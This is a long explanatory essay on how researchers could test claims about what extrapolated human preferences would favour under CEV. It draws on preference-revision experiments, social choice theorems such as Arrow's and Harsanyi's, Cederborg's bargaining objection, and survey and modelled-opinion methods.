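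Keeping an inconsistency also does not show that someone endorses it. Dominance is the rule that people should take a lottery that offers better chances of winning more money, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to break it. Participants still kept 49% of their violations of dominance. Some probably did not understand the explanation, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, people kept 33% of inconsistencies at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last.

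### Giving people more than one chance to revise

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, let people revise their choices repeatedly. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later to repeat the exercise. The students saw the same investments in different forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student chose differently in the two forms, the researchers showed both choices together and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change either choice, both or neither. Students who had made circular choices could rank the options or decline to.

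The students who took part twice revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs of choices. To see how often people revise just because someone asks, the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9% of these. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies between different forms of the same choice had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

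Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about an inconsistency may suggest that they ought to remove it. But one kind of inconsistency did not decline at all. Students chose differently when they could see earlier outcomes that might have happened but had not, such as a rise in their investments. Standard theory treats this information as irrelevant. If the students had only wanted to please the experimenters, they should have removed this inconsistency along with the rest. Some of them may really care how an outcome compares with what they could have had.

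Revision also made the students' answers less noisy. The variance of their errors fell by 70% in a statistical model that assumes people follow the standard theory. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the students' average willingness to take risks, though their estimates of that average are imprecise. If this pattern holds for other subjects, individual inconsistencies may matter less for a claim about a population's average than for a claim about what a particular person wants.

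### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea that errors hide a person's true preferences. They argue that many economists picture a perfectly rational agent inside each human being, whose wishes are distorted by the person's faulty psychology and would be revealed by removing the errors. But psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. The customer could know everything about both, reason perfectly and have complete self-control, and still feel more like eating whatever is at the front. Since no mistake causes the difference, correcting mistakes would not remove it.

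The experiments fit this objection better in some cases than in others. People usually want to get out of a circle once they see it, but that does not prove they had a consistent ranking all along. Ana may make one up when a researcher asks for one. If she had a hidden ranking, different fair explanations should lead her to the same pizza. In the experiment with 147 people, many participants instead moved towards whichever argument they read, as they might if they had no settled preference between Savage's pattern and Allais's.

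Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose judging people's welfare from their choices alone, without assuming an inner agent. They rank option X above option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Suppose again that Ana picks pineapple when she sees all three toppings. She never chooses mushrooms when pineapple is available, so pineapple ranks above mushrooms. She never chooses onions when mushrooms are available, so mushrooms rank above onions. Pineapple and onions have no ranking because her choices between them conflict. She chooses onions from that pair but pineapple from all three. Pineapple is the only topping with nothing ranked above it, so it is the best choice on this criterion.

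If her choices conflicted more often, the approach might leave too many gaps to give much guidance. Bernheim's later version leaves fewer gaps by giving more weight to what he calls "decisions that merit deference" (quoted in Benjamin and colleagues), which are those people make when they can process information well. This rules out a choice that rests on a misunderstanding, but the cafeteria customer understands everything in both cases, so someone still has to decide whether the position of the cake should count.

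The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies instead that attributing consistent preferences to people is useful even if no such preferences exist in their heads. Benjamin and colleagues quote him describing these attributed preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to that person. Ana's revised ranking could be an account of this kind, even if she made it up that afternoon. If Ana still affirms it later, a tester could use it as proxy evidence without claiming to have discovered a hidden preference.

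Letting her revision decide is still a rule, since it gives the person who has seen the circle in her preferences authority over the person who hasn't. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that any definition of idealised preferences depends on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Most people seem to want to be consistent, but some may feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments and not in calm reflection, and they might reasonably object to a study that counts only their calm answers. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) proof that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality, so observing these people's behaviour would not settle the matter. Researchers can ask people which of their answers should count, though Franklin and colleagues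 warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

### When to fix the rule

Researchers must choose a rule before collecting data when different rules need different data. A study that only offered Ana two toppings can't show what she would pick from three. Weighing her wishes requires measuring how strong they are, and choosing the pizza she would enjoy most requires measuring enjoyment. Researchers who reuse an old survey can't ask respondents to reconsider contradictory answers, so they must either adopt a rule for handling them or report a range of results.

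If the rule could change the conclusion, they should also register it in advance, along with their measures. Otherwise, in the example, they could see the answers first and then choose the rule that gives 40% acceptance or the one that gives 48%.

A person's own revision can replace a rule chosen by the researchers if it does not depend much on how the researchers explain the inconsistency. They can check this by giving randomly chosen groups different explanations, each fair to both answers. If 40% of one group and 43% of another then accept the law, the choice of explanation made little difference. If the figures are 25% and 60%, the result depends largely on the explanation, and the researchers should fall back on another method, as Yudkowsky recommends for pizza. They need to say beforehand how large a gap would lead them to switch. They should also ask again some weeks later, since a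 revision that people soon abandon is a poor guide to what they would want after years of reflection.

Even then, some people will keep their inconsistencies. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 37% did. At that rate, about 11 of the 30 inconsistent participants in the example would remain undecided. If seven of the other 19 settled on accepting the law, acceptance would be between 37% and 48%, depending on how the researchers counted the 11. That range is wider than the five-point effect they were looking for, so they would need either a rule for counting these people or a larger effect.

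## Whether the rule for combining different people's preferences must be chosen first

Even after each person in a study has thought about artificial people and settled on their own consistent view, they may still disagree with one another. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people mildly prefer law A, which lets people own artificial people but not hurt them. The other 40 strongly prefer law B, which lets people create them but not own them. On a scale that everyone shares, the 60 have preferences of strength 1 and the 40 have preferences of strength 3.

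What this group wants depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the separate preferences into one choice:

- Under majority rule, A wins by 60 to 40.
- If we add up the strengths, B wins by 120 (40 × 3) to 60 (60 × 1).
- Under a rule that acts only on broad agreement, say among 80% of people, neither law wins.

Each rule has its merits. List's *Social Choice Theory* presents Kenneth May's (1952) proof that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But majority rule ignores how much people care, so 60 people get a small benefit while the other 40 suffer a large loss. The broad-agreement rule stops either group from imposing a new law on the other, but it leaves the existing law in place, whatever that is.

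If we add an option D, in which an AI turns everyone into paperclips, all 100 people rank it last, so every rule that respects unanimous preferences rejects it. A researcher can therefore test the claim that people would reject D without first choosing a rule, but needs a rule to test the claim that they would choose B. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, gives several reasons to doubt that there is a clearly correct rule for researchers to adopt.

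### Rankings alone

Consider a third law, C, which forbids creating artificial people at all, and a different group of 100:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A (own them) | B (create but not own) | C (none at all) |
| 33 | B (create but not own) | C (none at all) | A (own them) |
| 32 | C (none at all) | A (own them) | B (create but not own) |

All three rankings make sense. The 32 people in the last row would rather have no artificial people, but if there must be some, they want an owner to be responsible for each one. Yet A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. The group's preferences form a circle, as Ana's did with pizza toppings, even though each person's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

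Someone who controls the order of voting can use the circle to choose the winner. If the group first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

The Borda count avoids the circle by having each person give two points to their first choice and one to their second. A gets 102 points, B gets 101 and C gets 97. But if B is removed, C beats A by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. A study using this rule could therefore reach opposite conclusions about A and C depending on whether its questionnaire included B.

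Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule based on rankings has some such defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that we might want a rule to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
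- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting can violate social ordering, and the Borda count violates independence.

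Of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain matters most for deciding whether the rule must be chosen first. It requires a rule to work for every possible combination of preferences. Arrow included it because he imagined people choosing a rule before they knew anyone's preferences. Researchers who already have some evidence about preferences can accept a rule that works for the combinations they are likely to find.

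The three laws run from the most permissive (A) through B to the strictest (C). Suppose everyone has a favourite point on this line and likes a law less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Majority voting then produces no circles, provided the number of voters is odd or there is a way to break ties. Only the 32 people who rank B last don't fit this pattern. If reflection led them to prefer B to A, perhaps because they learned what ownership would involve, B would beat A by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence, published by Christian List and others in 2013, that deliberation sometimes brings people's rankings closer to such a pattern.

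Measuring preferences first can therefore make it easier to choose a rule. It also makes cheating easier, since anyone who has seen the rankings can work out who wins under each rule and pick the rule that gives the result they want. One remedy is to use a first sample only to look for circles, then choose the rule before testing the claim on a second sample.

### Adding strength of preference

Rankings are ordinal, meaning they show which option a person prefers but not by how much. Cardinal preferences also include strength. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions remain incompatible even with cardinal preferences, unless there is also some way to compare one person's preferences with another's.

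The first example assumed a shared scale. In practice, economists often measure the strength of a preference through gambles. Someone who would accept a large risk of D to get B instead of A must care a lot about the difference. This shows how large the gap between A and B is compared with that person's other gaps, but it doesn't provide a unit for comparing different people. If we tripled all the numbers for A's 60 supporters, the new numbers would describe the same choices, including every choice between gambles, but A would now win by 180 to 120.

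List explains that different rules require different comparisons between people. Adding up the strengths of people's preferences requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off, requires comparing how well off people are but not the size of their gains. A head-count rule picks the option that leaves the fewest people below some zero point, such as the level below which life is not worth living. It requires knowing only which side of zero each person is on. List finds this rule less convincing than the other two.

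Several people have proposed a common unit for comparing different people's preferences. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) suggested the firing rate of neurons, but the commenter Wei Dai replied that it seems morally indefensible to weigh people by whatever scale their brains happen to use.

Another approach is to put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. This seems fair, but it makes the result depend on which options are on the list. In the first example, with only A and B available, every supporter of A gives A a 1 and B a 0, and every supporter of B does the reverse. A wins by 60 to 40. Now add the paperclips, and suppose that on the original shared scale D is three units worse than each person's second choice:

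| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each of the 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 85 | 0 |

B now wins because the list includes D, which nobody wants. The supporters of A preferred it only mildly, and that preference looks small next to their strong aversion to D. Every rule that respects unanimity rejects D, but including D can still change which of the other options wins. A researcher who plans to rescale answers in this way has to settle the list of options first.

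*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) presents a related theorem, by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, as a serious objection to CEV. Commenters replied that the theorem assumes people's utility scales have no common unit, so it doesn't apply if utilities are added on a fixed scale. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that independence of irrelevant alternatives is morally compelling. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on the outcomes they care about. If people can also pay to prevent an outcome, removing a dreadful option changes how much they have left to spend on the others, and he thought it should.

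Survey researchers could imitate this by giving each participant 100 points to divide among several issues. The points would show what each person cares about most, but not whether two people who each give 50 points to the same issue care equally about it. Giving everyone the same number of points is a decision to count people equally, which someone could reject if they think people with more at stake should have more influence.

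People can also grade the options, for instance as good, acceptable or terrible. Ranking the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for grades instead of rankings. But this works only if people use the grades in roughly the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if one person means by "terrible" what another means by "acceptable", a problem closely related to Arrow's arises.

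### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi asked what a group's preferences must look like if they are as consistent as those of a perfectly rational individual. His theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, and has three premises:

1. Each person prefers whichever lottery gives them the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities).
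2. The group's preferences also follow some utility function in this way.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. By the third premise, the group must be indifferent between lotteries that give every person the same expected utility, so its utility depends only on theirs. A coin toss between two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between them, both for each person and for the group. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, preserves this relationship for every mixture of lotteries. Majority rule is not a weighted sum of utilities, because it counts a slight preference as much as an intense one.

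*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI that acts for humanity. If the AI satisfies similar premises, it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but the theorem does not supply the weights. In the first example, B wins if everyone has the same weight, but A wins if each of its supporters has more than twice the weight of each B supporter.

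The premises above allow zero or negative weights. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), all the weights are positive under a stronger unanimity condition, which says the group must prefer one option to another if at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. The weights may still not be unique. If two people have identical preferences, giving each a weight of 1 has the same effect as giving one of them 1.9 and the other 0.1. Ruling this out requires, for each person, a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

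Sen's deeper objection was that the weights have meaning only relative to the scales chosen for the utilities. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" is not a definite instruction until someone has chosen the scales. Harsanyi's theorem therefore leaves us with the same problem of comparing people's utilities.

Philosophers also dispute whether these utilities measure how good people's lives are. Sen and John Weymark argued that they might only describe how people choose between gambles, in which case the theorem does not support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise numerical meaning of its own. CEV can partly avoid this dispute because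 it combines what people want, which need not be what is good for them. But the dispute still affects a study that uses gambles to measure how strongly people want something, because a cautious person may refuse a gamble on B without caring any less about B.

The first premise is also questionable. In the experiments described earlier, many people broke the rules of expected utility and kept their choices after someone pointed this out. If they would still break these rules after a full extrapolation, the theorem does not apply to them.

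### Coherence as a rule

CEV includes a partial rule for handling disagreement. The 2004 proposal calls for action only where extrapolated wishes cohere, taking into account both their strength and the number of people who share them. Yudkowsky also gives more weight to wishes that rest on a settled philosophy, and less to opponents whose wishes are muddled. He wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

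Law A would probably fail this test, because its 60 supporters care only mildly and a minority with strong preferences can counter a majority with weak ones. But B might fail too. It has 40 strong supporters and 60 mild opponents, and the proposal contains no formula for deciding whether that much mild opposition blocks it. Coherence gives clear predictions only in cases like D, where everyone is on the same side.

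In his later account, Yudkowsky says that an AI should not act on matters where people's wishes fail to cohere, so it would impose neither law. This favors whichever law is already in force. If that were A, its supporters would get what they wanted even though people's wishes did not cohere, while the 40 would need overwhelming support to change it.

He also describes a simpler case in which two people want juice and only one kind is available. The helper should bring a kind that both like. If there isn't one, it should find a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and use something like a coin toss to decide who gets their way. Even this modest idea of helping includes an aggregation rule, which differs from the ones above because it uses chance.

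By the end of the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about where the rules for coherence belong. If people could replace the initial procedure only by reaching a broad compromise, they might never agree on a better one, especially if they wanted to remove the compromise requirement itself. He decided that the rules might suit a world people live in later, but belonged in the initial procedure only if they did not make that procedure too hard to replace. Anyone who tests a claim about CEV therefore has to say which version they mean.

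### Letting people choose the rule

If the extrapolated people disagree about which rule to use, they cannot settle it by voting unless a rule for combining their votes has already been chosen. Suppose the 60 supporters of A favour majority rule with strength 1, because it gives them the law they want, and the 40 supporters of B favour adding up strengths, with strength 3. Majority rule wins by 60 to 40 if they decide by majority, but adding up strengths wins by 120 to 60 if they decide that way instead.

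Yudkowsky accepted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers have to supply a first procedure good enough for people to use in choosing a better one. He said that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standards, and that he could accept this if all the results were good. He worried more about first procedures that people could not change later. For example, an AI that gave each person their own wish would have no way to combine people's wishes about changing the arrangement, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

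Researchers can test part of this by explaining several rules to people, asking which ones they would accept and how strongly they feel, and then combining the answers under each rule in turn. If every starting rule leads to the same final rule, the choice of starting rule matters less. The questions should concern disputes whose sides participants don't yet know. Otherwise people will choose the rule that favours their own side, as the supporters of A and B did.

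### Bargaining with a lottery in the background

Yudkowsky's bargaining scheme adapts a parliament that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for weighing conflicting moral theories. In Yudkowsky's version, a delegate negotiates for each extrapolated person, and a random draw would pick a dictator if the talks failed. The draw is only imaginary, but it gives minorities bargaining power. Without it, as Thomas Cederborg points out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

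The draw also gives malicious people their power. In Cederborg's example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst possible punishment, and their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others agree to a lesser one. The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can devise something far worse.

The earlier calculation, with 1% of people and a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, is one case of a general formula. If a share *p* of people would create a hell worth −*h* to each of the others, and heaven is worth +1, each of the others expects (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h* when the talks fail:

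| Share who want hell | How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | What the others expect if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | equally large | 0.98 |
| 1% | 10 times as large | 0.89 |
| 1% | 100 times as large | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 100 times as large | 0.899 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times as large | −0.001 |

The others would accept any deal worth more than the figure in the last column. In the first row, they would give up very little. In the third and fifth rows, they would accept almost any outcome that was no worse than nothing.

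A commenter on Cederborg's post expects the problem not to matter in practice, arguing that true fanatics are rare and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture after reflection. The commenter adds that minds designed for happiness might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering, which would keep *h* near 1. The table shows why rarity alone is not reassuring. The other two points would help if true, and researchers could collect some evidence about whether people give up such wishes as they reflect. Cederborg replies that his objection does not depend on fanatics, because under this rule *anyone* who wants to hurt others gains influence from that wish.

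Yudkowsky's 2023 note accepting the objection does not name a replacement for the random draw. Cederborg suggests ignoring any preference about a particular person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This rule removes the fanatics' threat, but it would also ignore a victim's wish to see an unrepentant attacker punished, unless the attacker agreed. Some people would consider that a defect, so they too would need to know the rule before they could predict the outcome.

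### Which claims need the rule first

Whether a researcher has to choose a rule before testing a claim depends on what the claim asserts.

Researchers can test the claim that everyone would reject D on reflection without first choosing a rule, because all the rules under serious discussion respect unanimity. When agreement is only nearly unanimous, the choice of rule can matter. If 99% of people reject an outcome and 1% want it, majority rule and the broad-agreement rule both exclude it, and so does adding up the strengths of people's preferences, unless the 1% care at least 99 times as much. But in the parliament, that 1% might get most of what they want. Since no survey can establish perfect unanimity, researchers should say which rules they are setting aside even when they test a claim of unanimity.

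Other claims hold under every plausible rule even though people disagree, and a sensitivity analysis can identify them. The researcher applies several rules to the same answers, varies the uncertain numbers and checks whether the conclusion changes. Suppose that 85 people prefer B with strength 2 and 15 prefer A with strength 3. B wins by 85 to 15 under majority rule, passes the 80% threshold for broad agreement, and wins by 170 to 45 when we add up strengths. For A to win under the last rule, the 15 would have to care nearly four times as much as the study found. In the original group, the analysis would stop immediately because A wins under one rule and B under another.

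The researcher still has to list in advance the plausible rules and the range of weights to try. People who disagree about the best rule may find it easier to agree on a list that includes their favourite.

Claims about the overall winner, such as "CEV would adopt B", need the rule first unless the sensitivity analysis gives the same answer under every rule tested. For example, Yudkowsky's prediction that a small, strongly opposed minority would prevent cruelty to animals could be true if we add up the strengths of people's preferences but false under majority rule. He made the prediction with the parliament in mind, and has since rejected the fallback that its bargaining relied on. A study of how many people care about animals, and how much, would still be useful, but nobody could say whether it confirmed the prediction without first naming a replacement.

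### Collecting answers before choosing

Even in these cases, the rule only has to come before the test of the claim. Researchers can interview people years earlier, provided they record what later rules might need:

| Rule | What the study must record |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | Each person's choice between every pair of options |
| Borda count | A full ranking of a fixed list |
| Median grade | A grade for each option, and evidence that people use the grades alike |
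| Weighted sum | Strength of preference, and some basis for comparing it between people |
| Maximin | How well off each person would be under each option, on a comparable scale |
| Head-count | Whether each option would leave the person above or below zero |
| Coherence | Strength, contradictions between answers, and how predictable the answers are |
| Cederborg's restriction | Whom each preference concerns, and whether that person approves of counting it |

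Many surveys ask only for a favourite, which is not enough for most of these rules. In the three-law example, such a survey would show 35 people for A, 33 for B and 32 for C, but not the circle. Asking for a full ranking and a rating of strength takes a few more minutes per person. Recording strength in two ways, such as ratings and a budget of points, would also show whether the result depends on how strength is measured.

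If each participant decides privately what "10 out of 10" means, researchers can't put the answers on a common scale afterwards. They can reduce this problem by describing the same reference points to everyone, such as losing a job and losing a child, and asking people to place their preferences between them. The comparison is still imperfect because people may not suffer equally from the same loss, so the sensitivity analysis should allow for some people using the scale quite differently.

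## Surveys and statistical estimates of informed opinion

Asking people is the cheapest way to collect the answers a test needs. A researcher can ask what people value now, or what they expect they would value after learning more and thinking longer. Neither answer is an extrapolated preference, because the first describes people as they are and the second is a guess about a state of mind they have never been in. Both can still serve as proxy evidence, given a suitable bridge assumption.

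### Asking people what they value

Many claims about what humanity would want depend on how people weigh suffering against happiness, or against not existing at all. The blogger Scott Alexander put questions of this kind to 1,090 people, whom he recruited through social media, and published the answers in *Survey Results* (2016). He told them to think only of their own happiness and asked, among other things:

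- whether they would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their lives as a McDonald's cashier, working 16 hours a day with no days off
- whether they would rather have ten more happy years or live to 120 and be unhappy most of the time
- whether they would prefer a world of 100 trillion trillion miserable beings, none quite miserable enough to wish they had never been born, or a utopia of one million
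- how likely heaven would have to be before they preferred a world with heaven and hell to one where death is the end.

People disagreed strongly. On the last question, 320 wanted to be certain of heaven, while 69 said they would accept even certain damnation. Those 69 are about 6% of the sample, close to the share who failed a simple attention check in the Corion experiments, so they may have answered carelessly, though some may have meant it.

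Alexander expected people who chose oblivion in one question to choose it in the others, but most of the correlations were weak, though statistically significant. Opinions on whether it is good to create new people had almost no connection with the other answers, except those to the question about the two worlds, which raises the same issue in different words. A single survey question therefore can't test the claim that people would prefer oblivion to suffering. Supporters of the claim need to say which choices it covers, and researchers should test it with several questions.

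Part of the disagreement came from the wording. One reader said they would take the long life if they were unhappy 60% of the time but not 95%, and the question said only "most". Others chose the cashier's job because they could still talk to customers. Another liked the sound of ten more happy years but suspected they would want to change their answer when the years were up. These people pictured different lives, or the same life from different points in time, and may not differ much in their values. Researchers can test the effect of wording, like the effect of an explanation, by comparing randomly chosen groups. If "create a world" gets 30% support and "allow a world to continue" gets 60%, the survey has not measured a general attitude to that world.

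A separate problem is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do when their answer has consequences. A survey respondent loses nothing by condemning cruelty to artificial people, but would lose income by giving up a profitable artificial servant. Researchers can attach a small consequence, for instance by letting participants either keep $10 or give it to a group that campaigns for the law they say they support. This shows whether they care enough to pay $10, but not what they would do with a fortune at stake. Researchers cannot attach real consequences to a choice between oblivion and hell.

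Alexander's respondents were also volunteers from the audience of one blog, so the percentages are weak evidence about humanity as a whole. The respondents' disagreement is more informative, because if people who read the same blog are split on these questions, it would be surprising if everyone else agreed.

Closed questions also limit people to the values on the list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, instead analysed answers to an open question from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries each described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources for every claim, others wanted the opinions of experts, and others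 wanted unpopular views included. On other matters, such as how human an AI should seem, some people asked for what others rejected.

A survey that asked "Should AI be truthful?" would probably find near-unanimity and miss these differences in meaning. Vague questions make it easy to confirm claims that people's values converge, so a test of convergence should include cases where the different meanings lead to different choices. However, the open answers average only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" and not deeply reflective. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. People may also care about values they didn't mention, so 49% is not the share of people who care about truth.

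### Comparing what people say with what they choose

If people can't describe even their present preferences accurately, their statements are a poor starting point for extrapolation. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how much a description leaves out. They had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The participants' pay depended partly on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions. They then made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many of these the language model Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different kinds of information:

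| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's earlier choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The written instructions did six percentage points better than having no information, and the earlier choices did nine points better. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. The third row suggests that people found it hard to put their preferences into words but could in principle have done so, since an AI that saw their choices did it fairly well. Ellis and Huang found similar main results when they repeated the analysis with another model, GPT-5.4, but the instructions it wrote were no better than people's own.

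Participants were also poor judges of how well they had described their own preferences. They had to decide whether the AI should follow their instructions or their earlier choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked whichever predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. If people misjudge how well they have just described their taste in lotteries, we should be cautious about surveys that ask them to predict their moral views after years of reflection.

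Researchers can test over short periods how well people forecast their own changes of mind. In the hypothetical study of artificial people, they could ask participants on the first morning which law they expect to choose at the end of the second day, then compare the forecasts with the choices. If the forecasts are accurate, later studies could ask for them instead of running the whole programme. Forecasts would be useless for this purpose if most participants expected no change and a third of those participants did change.

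Ellis and Huang judged both methods by how well they predicted a person's next choices, which may not be the choices the person would endorse. Earlier choices outperformed instructions most among participants who often showed patterns like Allais's. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of instructions by about 4.1 points and of earlier choices by 2.6. Someone who regards these patterns as mistakes might prefer an AI that follows the instructions, because it would not copy them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were divided over whether to correct such patterns, so neither choices nor instructions deserve automatic priority.

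*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a second 2026 study using PRISM, found that the match between statements and behaviour depends on what researchers compare. Before talking to any AI, 1,396 participants said how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Response length, which the survey had not mentioned, had the strongest link to the scores. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on average.

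Chen and colleagues then examined whether people who gave a quality high priority also gave higher scores to responses that had it. They found no reliable connection when they measured the qualities from the text, such as by counting numbers and names as a sign of informativeness. But they found a clear connection when they measured each quality by how strongly other participants had perceived it in the model that wrote the response. For example, participants who cared more than usual about creativity gave relatively high scores to models that other people found creative. A researcher who had used only the text measures would have missed this connection and concluded that people do not know what they want, when the measures may have been at fault.

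Concrete statements predicted concrete behaviour better than general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, whereas people's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length. No kind of personal information helped much in predicting which response someone would prefer. A model with no information about the individual ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while improving the general model raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, which is probably too few to learn much about one person, and all the responses came from models of late 2023.

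These findings favour asking about particular cases in the study of artificial people. Asking "Should an owner be free to switch off an artificial servant that begs to continue?" would reveal more about someone's vote than asking "How important is kindness to artificial people?" The findings also show why researchers shouldn't treat behaviour as the true preference and statements as noise. A participant who learned that they had been rewarding long answers might well say that they had never wanted length for its own sake, and that the survey had recorded their preference correctly.

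### Estimating what informed people would say

Surveys of this kind record opinions as they are. Political scientists have also tried to calculate from survey data what a population would think if it knew more. Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, places this work in an old dispute over whether people can be mistaken about their own political interests. One answer, which he takes from Jane Mansbridge, is that people's interests are "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". For Mansbridge, perfect information includes what people would know after living through the results of each choice. Her view is very close to the full-information theories of a person's good.

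The simplest approach would be to count only the opinions of people who know a lot. But they differ from everyone else in income, education and much besides, so their opinions may reflect their circumstances as well as their knowledge. The informed-opinion estimate tries to separate the two by comparing better- and worse-informed people from similar backgrounds. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes the method and proposes that countries use it to decide elections. Everyone would still vote, but the result would depend on how a statistical model expects them to have voted if informed. The calculation has five steps:

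1. Measure each person's knowledge with a quiz, for example on who holds which office and which party controls the legislature. Express the score as a number *K* from 0 (no correct answers) to 1 (all correct).
2. Record each person's opinion and their background, such as age, income, education, religion and party.
3. Fit a regression, a statistical model that predicts the opinion from knowledge, background, and the interactions between them. An interaction allows knowledge to have different effects on different groups.
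4. Set everyone's *K* to 1, leave their backgrounds as they are, and have the model predict their opinions again.
5. Average these predictions over the population and compare the result with the original survey.

For a question with two answers, the model in step 3 is usually a logistic regression. If *Xᵢ* describes the background of person *i*, the probability that this person supports a policy is

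*Pᵢ* = *F*(*a* + *b Kᵢ* + *c Xᵢ* + *d Kᵢ Xᵢ*), where *F*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function *F* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The data determine *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *d* measures the interaction. If *X* includes several characteristics, each has its own *c* and *d*. Setting *Kᵢ* to 1 and averaging over all *N* people gives

informed support = (1/*N*) × the sum over everyone of *F*(*a* + *b* + (*c* + *d*) *Xᵢ*).

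An invented case with two groups shows how this works:

| | Share of population | Support in the survey | Support among informed members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Support in the survey is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. In the formula, let *X* be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and suppose that the fitted model has *a* + *b* = −0.20 and *c* + *d* = 0.20. An informed member of A then supports the policy with probability *F*(0) = 0.50, and an informed member of B with probability *F*(−0.20) = 0.45. Informed support is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 45% = 48%, which is less than a majority.

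The model needs the interaction because knowledge goes with lower support in group A and higher support in group B. Without it, the model would have to move both groups in the same direction. The estimate can also help test claims about convergence. In this example, the groups are 30 points apart in the survey but only five points apart among informed people. In other cases, the informed members of two groups might be further apart than the rest.

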